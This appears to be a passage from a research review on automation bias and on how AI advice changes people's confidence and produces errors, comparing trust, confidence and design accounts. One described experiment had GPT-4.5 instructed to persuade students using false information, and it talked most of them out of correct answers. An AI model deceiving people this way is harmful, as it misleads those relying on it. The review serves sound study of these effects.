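The studies differ in whether the AI agreed with people and whether it showed how confident it was.

| Study | Agreement with the person's own answer | AI confidence score shown | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | At least 69% of cases when the AI gave advice | Yes | Moved towards the AI's, mostly upwards |
| Colombatto and colleagues | No complete plan to compare with the advice | No | Rose |
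| Soleimanof and Neufeld, as described by Salvador | Never | None mentioned | Fell |
| Daish and colleagues | About half of cases, by design | No | No reliable change |

Agreement between the AI and the person seems to explain the direction of the change better than a displayed score does, although this is an inference from comparing the studies, and none of them tested it. Confidence rose when the AI mostly agreed with people or supplied an answer they did not yet have, fell when it always disagreed, and hardly changed when agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The event planners became more confident without a displayed score, so a score is not necessary for confidence to rise.

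Showing operators an AI system's confidence score may affect how much their own confidence changes. In the experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues, participants' confidence ratings were slightly higher when they saw the system's confidence (5.7 versus 5.6). Participants who chose for themselves were also more accurate with this information (82% versus 79%), so the small rise in confidence may have been justified.

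Over time, agreement may raise an operator's confidence more than conflict lowers it. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people who get no feedback use their own confidence to judge advisers. If so, a screener who is sure of her answer will treat a conflicting verdict as a sign that the system is poor, and lose less confidence than she should. When the system agrees with her, she will become surer of her answer and think better of the system. Over many bags, this could make her steadily more confident without making her more accurate.

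None of these experiments tested professional operators at their own work. The radiologists and dermatologists in earlier experiments moved only slightly towards the AI's ratings, so the confidence of trained professionals may drift less in any one session. But operators can use the same system for years, and many seldom learn whether their decisions were right. In the income experiment, the drift was stronger and lasted longer among people who got no feedback.

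## Errors people make with AI that they would not make alone

If AI advice can make people more confident without making them more accurate, it may also lead them into errors they would not make alone. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared people who use automated advice with people who work without it. The results leave little doubt that these errors occur, but explaining them is much harder.

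### Cockpits and mammograms

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students in a simple flight simulation watched gauges for events that called for a response. The gauges were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that announced most of these events. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid on the same events. The aid also gave some wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed about 65% of them.

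The omission errors are a clear case of harm from automation, because students without the aid noticed nearly all of the events that students with the aid missed. But the students were novices doing several tasks at once. The best early evidence on professionals comes from breast screening.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which 20 trained readers decided which of 60 women to recall for further tests, with help from software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had handled wrongly. When the software had left a cancer unmarked, readers who used it recalled 21% of the patients, compared with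 46% for readers who worked without it. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the readers may account for part of this gap.

A later analysis of 50 readers found that the software affected strong and weak readers differently. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo and colleagues estimated that the software raised detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered detection of the difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. Six readers is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because the software cannot cause a weak reader to miss a difficult cancer that the reader would have missed anyway.

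*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) compared radiologists by experience. All 27 radiologists saw, beside each mammogram, a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
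| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped people resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of these errors the suggestions caused. This result is compatible with the one for the six best readers, because Dratsch and colleagues measured how often people resisted wrong advice, while Povyakalo and colleagues measured how much worse people did with the computer's help than alone. Experts can resist wrong advice more often than less experienced readers and still lose more accuracy when they use the computer.

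### Questions chosen so that the AI was wrong

Following an AI that is usually right is usually sensible, so the errors it causes are hard to see among those it corrects. In their film-question experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each faced six questions, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*.

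In the first experiment, people could ask the live model a question, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later experiments avoided these failures by showing one of three recorded answers. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a team in white, match answers the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who always copied the AI would therefore have got about 11% right.

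In some conditions, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing if they declined to answer. In the fifth experiment (Study 4), the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Each cell in the table gives the figure for people without AI, then for people with it.

| Study | Advice | Payment | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
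| 1a | Live, on request | No | 36% → 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | Recorded, on request | No | 44% → 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | Recorded, on request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| 2 | Recorded, on request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| 3 | Recorded, on request | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 88% |
| 3 | Recorded, on request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
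| 4 | Recorded, automatic | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| 4 | Recorded, automatic | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, the extra wrong answers, between 34 and 53 of every 100 responses, are AI-induced errors. In the unpaid conditions of Studies 3 and 4, nearly two-thirds of the increase corresponds to fewer refusals and the rest to fewer correct answers. A study that forced everyone to answer would have missed the larger part of the harm because no one could have refused.

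The advice misled people whether or not they asked for it. Refusals almost vanished in Study 4, where the answer appeared automatically, just as they did when people had to request it. This matters for operators such as baggage screeners, who see the red frame without asking for it.

Payment made people more careful. In Study 3, it reduced the number of questions on which people with access to AI asked for its answer from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. They also declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But most of the harm remained. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI in that study would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on refusals, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

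Only Study 2 recorded confidence. Unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI, close to their accuracy of 28%. With AI, it averaged 76, far above their accuracy of 10%. Refusals to answer explain little of this difference in confidence. Even if everyone who declined had rated their confidence at zero, the people who answered without AI would have averaged only about 36.

### Did the confidence cause the errors?

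Two explanations fit these results equally well. The AI may have made people more confident, and that confidence led them to answer when they should have held back. Or people may have copied the AI because it was easy, then reported high confidence because the answer came from a computer. In that case, making them less confident would not have prevented the errors. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because access to AI changed confidence and accuracy together.

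The confidence rating is also ambiguous. People who copy an answer about a turtle they have never seen have almost no evidence except the AI's answer. When they say they are 76% sure, they are in effect estimating how likely the AI is to be right. Their rating is decision confidence by definition, but it depends almost entirely on a belief about the AI, which a trust theorist would count as part of trust. None of the five experiments measured trust, so nobody can check how closely it correlated with confidence.

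In Study 2, paying people who had AI reduced their wrong answers from 89% to 81%, but their average confidence hardly changed (75.9 without payment and 73.5 with it, a difference that could be chance). People who rejected the AI's answer may have become surer of their own while others became less sure of the AI's, which could have left the average nearly the same.

The size of the effect depends on the questions and the AI, since newer models the researchers tried answered several of them correctly. The participants were online workers doing a trivial task, with no responsibility for the outcome.

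### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured trust. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Participants worked on seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

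In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a university laboratory, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI available, gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its advice was wrong, they followed the advice 80% of the time. Wrong advice turned about 14 of every 100 answers from right to wrong, even though many people never asked for it.

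Although the AI was wrong half the time, it raised accuracy across both kinds of puzzle by 5 points, to about 51%. Confidence rose by 12 points, from 65 to 77, so some of the extra confidence was justified, but probably not all of it. Participants rated their confidence only once, for all seven puzzles, so the rating is a poor measure of decision confidence.

In the third experiment, 450 people online rated how sure they were of their answer after each puzzle. They were slightly surer with AI available (82, against 78 without it). They were about as sure when the AI was wrong as when it was right, although they solved only 38% of the puzzles when it was wrong and 74% when it was right. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, because a rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being right.

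Half of these people also earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. Incentives and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but there is no sign that wrong advice lowered their accuracy by less. The people with incentives and feedback solved 64% of puzzles without AI and 46% when the AI was wrong, a drop of 19 points. The others solved 42% and 31%, a drop of 12 points. Each person had only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between the two drops may be chance.

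In the second experiment, people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit (72%) as with no limit (75%). Those who rejected the advice under time pressure usually failed to find the right answer themselves.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of doing so were about 3.5 times higher for each additional standard deviation of trust. The trust view predicts this for people who use the same system on the same cases. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so those who had caught the chatbot in a mistake may have trusted it less as a result.

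### A poor record does not stop an assistant from persuading people

If people make these errors because they trust an assistant too much, they should stop once they see that it is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested this with 123 psychology students. The students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, using false information if necessary.

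In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each one, the students learned which answer was correct. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students persuaded in the fifth | Reliability rating at the end (out of 7) |
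|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 |

The assistant's record clearly mattered, which supports the trust view. Yet most students followed an assistant that had been wrong all four times and that they rated as unreliable. Jones and colleagues estimate that the students were so unsure of their answers that about 40% would have changed them by chance. Low trust reduced the errors but didn't prevent them, as with the breast-screening readers who mistrusted their software.

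Overall accuracy in the fifth conversation fell only slightly, from 51% to 47%, although most students changed their answers. Of the students who had been right, 82% gave up the right answer, and the assistant persuaded 76% of those who had been wrong to correct theirs. The assistant therefore induced errors in about four in ten of all students and corrected errors in nearly as many.

Average confidence on these questions rose from 21 to 76. Some of this rise would probably have happened without the assistant, because the researchers picked questions on which each student's first rating was unusually low. But this selection is unlikely to explain an increase of 55 points.

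This experiment is one of the few that recorded confidence before the advice. Across all the conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the student, each extra 10 points of initial confidence was associated with about 11% lower odds of being persuaded. A student who began at 90 therefore had less than half the odds of one who began at 20. The confidence view predicts this pattern, but students may have been easier to persuade on questions where they were less confident simply because they knew less about them.

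An assistant instructed to persuade is also unlike most systems that operators use, such as software that marks an X-ray with a red frame without any argument. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with the assistant persuaded people much more often than a bare statement of its answer.

### How the three accounts fare

The trust view has the most direct support, because trust was correlated with following wrong advice in the puzzles and a better record made the assistant more persuasive. It also offers a simple explanation for the film questions, that people thought the AI knew far more about films than it did. It has more trouble explaining the effect of payment. Paid participants consulted the AI less and made fewer errors, even though the AI and its answers were the same and participants got no new evidence about its quality. Lee and See's theory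 can account for this by appealing to risk, but then trust is only part of the explanation.

The confidence view predicted that AI would lead people to decide when they would otherwise have held back, and the film experiments are by far the best evidence for this. It also predicted that people would abandon right answers they were unsure of, and most students did so in the fifth conversation. But neither the film experiments nor the puzzle experiments recorded how sure people were before they saw the AI's answer, so they cannot show that doubt made people follow it or that new confidence stopped them from checking.

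The puzzles may illustrate the view's remaining prediction, that agreement strengthens a wrong first judgement. When the chatbot was wrong, it gave the answer that comes to mind first. People working alone often think "10 cents", feel a doubt and work it out again. If the chatbot also gives "10 cents", the doubt may disappear. These people would not have surrendered their own answer to the chatbot, because they had already thought of the same one. Recording people's first thoughts would show how often this happened, but Shaw and Nave recorded only final answers.

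That explanation is equally consistent with the information view, since the person and the chatbot would make the same mistake for the same reason, and the person would treat it as two opinions. Correlation neglect cannot explain the film questions, though, because most people knew too little about the films for their knowledge to overlap with the AI's. A supporter of the information view would point instead to the design of the advice. The recorded answers were fluent and definite, and none expressed doubt. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that such answers lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but the experiments did not compare definite answers with hesitant ones. Design also cannot fully explain the errors, because payment reduced them while the design stayed the same.

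### How much harm, and how much help?

Experiments that make an AI fail on purpose show that it can mislead people, but not how often it does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more natural setting, a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with AI teammates. On part of the quiz, each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and gave a final answer.

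Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When teams were right at first, they switched to a wrong answer from the AI only 1.7% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, they lost about 7 right answers and gained nearly 400.

The 1.7% figure understates how easily people were misled. In most of the cases it covers, at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little pressure to change it. When neither AI agreed, teams abandoned the right answer in 8 of 62 cases (12.9%). The gains may also be overstated, because teams may not have tried very hard on their first answers, which did not count towards the score and which they gave knowing that help was coming.

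Even 12.9% is far below the 80% who followed wrong advice in the puzzle experiment. The players knew their subject, discussed each question with teammates and had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's answers. Any of these could have made them less likely to follow wrong advice.

Confidence also seems to have mattered. Teams gave up a right answer 1.3% of the time when they were sure of it and 8.8% of the time when they were unsure. This fits the confidence view, but the second figure represents only 3 of 34 answers. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases, and did so more often if they had been confident. These are not AI-induced errors, because the teams were already wrong, but the first AI's agreement may have kept them from accepting the correction.

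Whether AI advice does more good than harm depends mainly on how often the AI is right. In the first puzzle experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. If people always responded this way, an AI would improve their average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Most systems in use would easily exceed that rate. The online workers in the ChatBench data gained 21 points with a chatbot's help.

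An improvement in average accuracy may not be enough for an operator, because some errors are more serious than others. Few airports would accept a system that saves a screener 50 needless hand searches but causes her to miss one gun, even though she makes fewer errors overall.

### Why accident records seldom settle the matter

Experiments with students and quiz players are weak evidence about operators whose mistakes can kill people. Accident records cover such operators but rarely contain the information needed to choose between the three accounts.

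On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The official findings give some support to each account. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned in training to trust its software, which sounds like misplaced trust. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and that the battery lacked the communications links needed for a wider picture of the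 airspace. These are failures of information and design. The crew also had only about a minute to decide and believed they were under attack.

The log does not record how sure the operators were when they fired. It would look the same whether a crew was 95% certain of an incoming missile or 55% certain but afraid to wait. Interviews cannot reliably recover the difference, because by then the operators know they have killed allied airmen, and that knowledge will affect how they remember their certainty.

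It is also unclear whether these errors were AI-induced. To find out, investigators would need to know what the same crew would have done in the same minute with only a radar track and no classification. The crew might have held fire or made the same mistake.

To find out whether high confidence helps explain why crews shot down friendly aircraft, the armed forces would have to record confidence in routine engagements and exercises, including those that ended well. Confidence ratings from only the crews that made this mistake would not be enough. Even if all of them had been highly confident, crews that correctly shot down enemy missiles might have been just as confident, and then high confidence would not explain the mistakes.

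## Does changing confidence reduce the errors?

If decision confidence causes AI-induced errors, correcting people's confidence should reduce those errors, even when the advice and their trust in the AI stay the same. For example, the baggage screener who gave up a right answer when she was only 55% sure should keep more of her right answers once training has raised her confidence to match her accuracy. If the training makes no difference, her low confidence was only a sign of some other cause.

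Most interventions are less selective than this. They change what people know or the order in which they work, along with any change in confidence, so a fall in errors is not enough to support the confidence view. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, payment reduced wrong answers although average confidence hardly changed.

### Teaching people how sure to be

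In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma and colleagues tried to correct people's confidence directly. They compared three methods (a thinking exercise, a betting exercise and real-time feedback), then combined this kind of training with AI advice. Cau and Spano (2025) summarise the results in *Beyond Awareness*. The methods improved calibration, and with real-time feedback people also made better decisions with AI. But better calibration was not enough to make people accept the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. It is also hard to attribute the better decisions to confidence alone, because feedback also teaches people about the task.

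Cau and Spano tested the feedback method again with 159 members of the US public, who predicted people's incomes. Everyone first made 20 predictions alone, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or appropriate. They then saw a chart of their confidence and accuracy before making another 20 predictions. This time, a third worked alone again, and a third saw an AI's answer and confidence score after giving their own answer. The rest had a personalised version. For most of them, it showed the AI's answer immediately when the AI's confidence score was high, and only after their own answer when the score was low. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases. What Cau and Spano call "self-confidence" is decision confidence, as in the study by Li and colleagues.

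In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across five confidence bands. Each cell gives this error for the first 20 predictions, then for the last 20.

| Group (53 people each) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfident people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% → 60% | 0.19 → 0.19 | 42 → 44 |
| AI after own answer | 63% → 70% | 0.19 → 0.09 | 49 → 25 |
| Personalised AI | 61% → 67% | 0.22 → 0.13 | 49 → 34 |

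People who worked alone throughout were no better calibrated in the last 20 predictions than in the first 20. Everyone got feedback during the first 20, so the feedback could have helped early on without showing up in this comparison. But 44 of the 53 were still overconfident at the end, so the feedback can't have helped much.

The feedback may be partly to blame. It treated every confident wrong answer as overconfident and every unsure right answer as underconfident. A person who is right on 80% of the answers she is 80% sure of would be told she was overconfident on one in five of them. The overall label was noisy too, because it allowed a gap of only 5 points between confidence and accuracy. Someone who always says 60%, and is right 60% of the time in the long run, would have about an even chance of getting the wrong label after 20 predictions.

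Accuracy did not improve without AI either. It rose by 6 or 7 points in the groups with AI, but people would have done better by copying the AI every time. When the AI was wrong, 86% of the final answers from overconfident people who saw its answer after giving their own were also wrong. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, and Cau and Spano do not report how people without AI did on the same cases, so we can't tell how many of the errors the AI caused.

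The better calibration in this group came largely from agreeing with the AI. People who agreed with it more had lower calibration error, and their error fell from 0.16 before they saw the advice to 0.09 afterwards. This looks like the drift towards the AI's confidence that Li and colleagues found. The AI's confidence scores were well calibrated, so anyone who copied its answers and scores would also become well calibrated, but would repeat all its mistakes.

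These results slightly favour the information view, because people improved only when the AI gave them something new. They are weak evidence against the claim that confidence causes errors, since feedback left the confidence of people working alone about as badly calibrated as before. The results therefore don't show whether correcting that confidence would have reduced errors.

### Showing how sure the AI is

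Designers can also show people how confident the AI is, without trying to change people's own confidence. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 undergraduates, who chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, a label described the adviser as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, which matched how often the advice with each label was right.

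Every student also worked with two displays. The basic one showed how the adviser weighed speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one, which the researchers call high transparency, also showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle. For instance, if the adviser had failed to account for rain on the route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful student could catch the mistake.

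| Condition | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display, no confidence label | 85% | 72% |
| Basic display with label | 87% | 72% |
| Fuller display, no confidence label | 91% | 73% |
| Fuller display with label | 91% | 73% |

The labels brought no reliable overall benefit, but students did use them. When the adviser was highly confident rather than somewhat confident, students accepted right advice more often (91% against 87%) but rejected wrong advice less often (64% against 74%). The labels changed how willing students were to follow the adviser but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so that label was a reason to check the advice rather than reject it.

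An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, had a better result. Pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft, and those who saw the system's changing confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the system's low-confidence advice was right just 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. With most real systems, that strategy would not work as well.

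The fuller display reduced errors, which favours the information view, but almost entirely because students accepted more right advice. They rejected wrong advice about as often as before, so the display did little to reduce the errors that the adviser induced. Trust also rose, from 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5, without making students more likely to accept wrong advice. This counts somewhat against a simple trust view, though the rise was small. Tatasciore and colleagues did not ask students how sure they were of their own decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the confidence view.

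*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a much larger effect of AI confidence. In the experiment, 184 members of the public answered 20 five-option logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label was appropriate (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

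The misleading labels also caused errors. The researchers compared how often people gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept it. The score was 0.14 with appropriate labels and 0.46 with misleading ones, where zero means that nobody gave up a correct answer. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, misleading labels made people much more likely to reject the correction.

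The comparison mainly shows that people follow advice more when its label says "high". It does not show that people do 18 points better with a well-calibrated system than with a badly calibrated one, because everyone used the same AI. Its high and low labels were appropriate on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, so taken together they were almost useless. The two sets also contained different puzzles, and the order was fixed. Differences between puzzles may explain the odd result that wrong answers labelled "medium" misled people even less (0.07) than those labelled "low".

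Even so, a fixed level of trust in the system cannot explain how the labels affected people's use of advice. The effect fits the information and design view, although it could also fit the trust view if each label changed people's trust in that particular answer. People rated their own confidence before and after the advice, which could have helped test the confidence view. But Fregosi and colleagues used those ratings only as part of a combined score, so we can't tell whether the labels worked by making people surer.

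### Making people decide first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. On the trust view, this should help because even people who trust the AI have to look at the evidence, while on the confidence view, it gives them a chance to form a judgement they are confident enough to keep when the AI's advice is bad.

In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), answering before seeing the AI's prediction made people more likely to accept its mistakes. The researchers asked 298 people, recruited online from 29 countries, to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction straight away, and the rest gave their own answer first. The AI was wrong about four of the students. In those cases, the odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer were about 1.6 times higher for people who had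 answered first. The researchers suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion.

Reported trust does not explain the difference. Among people who saw no explanation of the AI's predictions, those who decided first reported, if anything, slightly lower trust (3.20 against 3.25 out of 5), yet they too followed more wrong advice. Across all participants, the correlation between trust and agreement with the AI was only 0.25. The result therefore supports the view that design matters, although this design had the opposite of its intended effect. It may also count against the confidence view, but Spillner and colleagues did not measure confidence, and deciding first may not have made anyone surer.

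The same may not be true of professionals. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with veterinary radiologists, who agreed with an AI less often when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation and confidence score. This suggests that professionals hold on to a first answer more firmly than lay people predicting students' futures, although less agreement does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

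### What people feel when they switch

*Not All Trust is the Same* has no group without AI, so it can't show which errors the AI induced. The last experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* comes closer to showing this. In it, 86 lay people in Germany judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They did one block of 40 pairs without AI and one with the AI's verdict beside the faces. In the remaining block, they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

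The paper reports that people accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of decisions when they saw it only after a disagreement, compared with 2.1% when it was always on display. That sounds like a success, but it leaves out people who made the same mistake as the AI on their own and so never saw its verdict. The paper's percentages can be turned into counts of wrong answers:

| | Wrong first answers, before any advice | Wrong final answers, advice only after disagreement | Wrong answers, advice always on display |
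|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (258 decisions) | 66 | 97 | 73 |
| AI right (3,182 decisions) | 338 | 138 | 192 |

When the AI's verdict appeared only to contradict people, there were 31 AI-induced errors, in which people changed a right first answer to a wrong one after seeing an incorrect verdict. When the verdict was always displayed, people gave only seven more wrong answers than they had before any advice, a difference that could be chance. The first arrangement was meant to protect people from bad advice but seems to have induced more errors, although it also corrected 200 mistakes and produced the fewest wrong answers overall. People's general trust in the AI is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same people used the same AI in both blocks. The design may explain it, since a verdict that appears only to contradict someone may be harder to ignore.

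After each disagreement, people were less sure of their final answer if they had wrongly switched to the AI's answer or wrongly kept their own than if they had rightly rejected the AI's. This could fit the confidence view's prediction that people abandon right answers when in doubt, but not the idea that AI makes people confidently wrong.

These doubts would have been little use as a warning, because people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one were no more confident than people who made errors. Of the 231 switches, 31 were mistakes, so a supervisor who rechecked every doubtful switch would mostly be rechecking answers that the AI had rightly corrected.

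### Keeping the two judgements apart

All these designs leave one person to weigh the AI's answer against her own. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding this with a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose the baggage screener and her colleague are each right on 70% of bags and the system on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. If *p* is each person's accuracy and *q* the system's, the procedure is right with probability

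*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*.

She and the system are both right on 56% of bags. The two people outvote a wrong system on another 9.8%, and her colleague and the system correctly outvote her on 16.8%. The majority vote is therefore right on about 83% of bags, compared with the 80% she could reach by making the best possible use of the system's verdicts herself.

However, the procedure helps only on bags where the system is right. Out of 1,000 bags, the system is right on 800. The screener alone would get 560 of these right, and the procedure raises that to 728. On the other 200, she would get 140 right alone, but the procedure gets only 98 right because both people have to be right to overrule the system.

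Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, which contained nearly 42,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Most were lay people, but some were dermatologists or doctors examining the bowel. Overall, the procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than people who received AI advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people deciding alone.

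People with advice were better at rejecting wrong AI answers because they seldom changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept a correct answer 80% of the time but accepted a correction only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, so their errors can coincide even when they judge separately.

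This is the best support in these studies for the information and design view, because the procedure improves accuracy without changing anyone's trust or confidence. But it does not eliminate AI-induced errors. Although nobody in the tree gives up a right answer under the AI's influence, the AI's answer can still help outvote a person who was right. The comparison is also somewhat biased in the procedure's favor, because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and nobody compared it with two people who both had AI advice. The researchers combined answers that people had already given instead of running a live trial. In live use, operators might take less care if they knew that someone else would settle any disagreement.

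### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies changed people's decision confidence while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could try to do this with trained screeners in a simulator by choosing which of their practice decisions to give feedback on. All the feedback would be true, but one group would mostly hear about bags they had judged correctly, and the other about bags they had got wrong. Work by Katyal and colleagues, which Cau and Spano cite, suggests that positive and negative feedback can shift people's general confidence in their performance. Researchers would still have to check that the feedback in the simulator also shifted confidence in individual decisions, without making either group more accurate.

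Both groups would then see the same record of the AI's past performance and rate their trust in it. If their trust differed, the experiment could not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of trust. Both groups would then judge the same images, first giving their own answer and confidence, and then answering with the same AI verdicts. They could also refer a bag to a supervisor, so that the researchers could see whether the AI made them less willing to suspend judgement.

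Counting AI-induced errors would require some screeners in each group to judge the same images without AI. The AI-induced errors would be the additional wrong decisions that screeners made with AI, compared with those without it, on bags the AI had misjudged. Each group needs its own comparison because a change in confidence could alter how often screeners refer bags even without AI.

The confidence view predicts that the more confident screeners would give up fewer right answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them. They should also refer fewer bags and be less likely to look again when the AI agreed with their mistakes. The researchers would need to count abandoned right answers and uncorrected mistakes separately, since a fall in one could hide a rise in the other. The trust and information views predict little difference between the groups, because both groups would have the same trust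 in the AI and the same evidence.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the face-matching one, which had only three wrong verdicts per person in each block. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10% in the share of right answers that screeners abandon, each group would need about 680 cases in which the AI contradicted a right answer. That means at least 34 screeners per group with 20 such cases each, and probably more, because some screeners change their minds far more readily than others.
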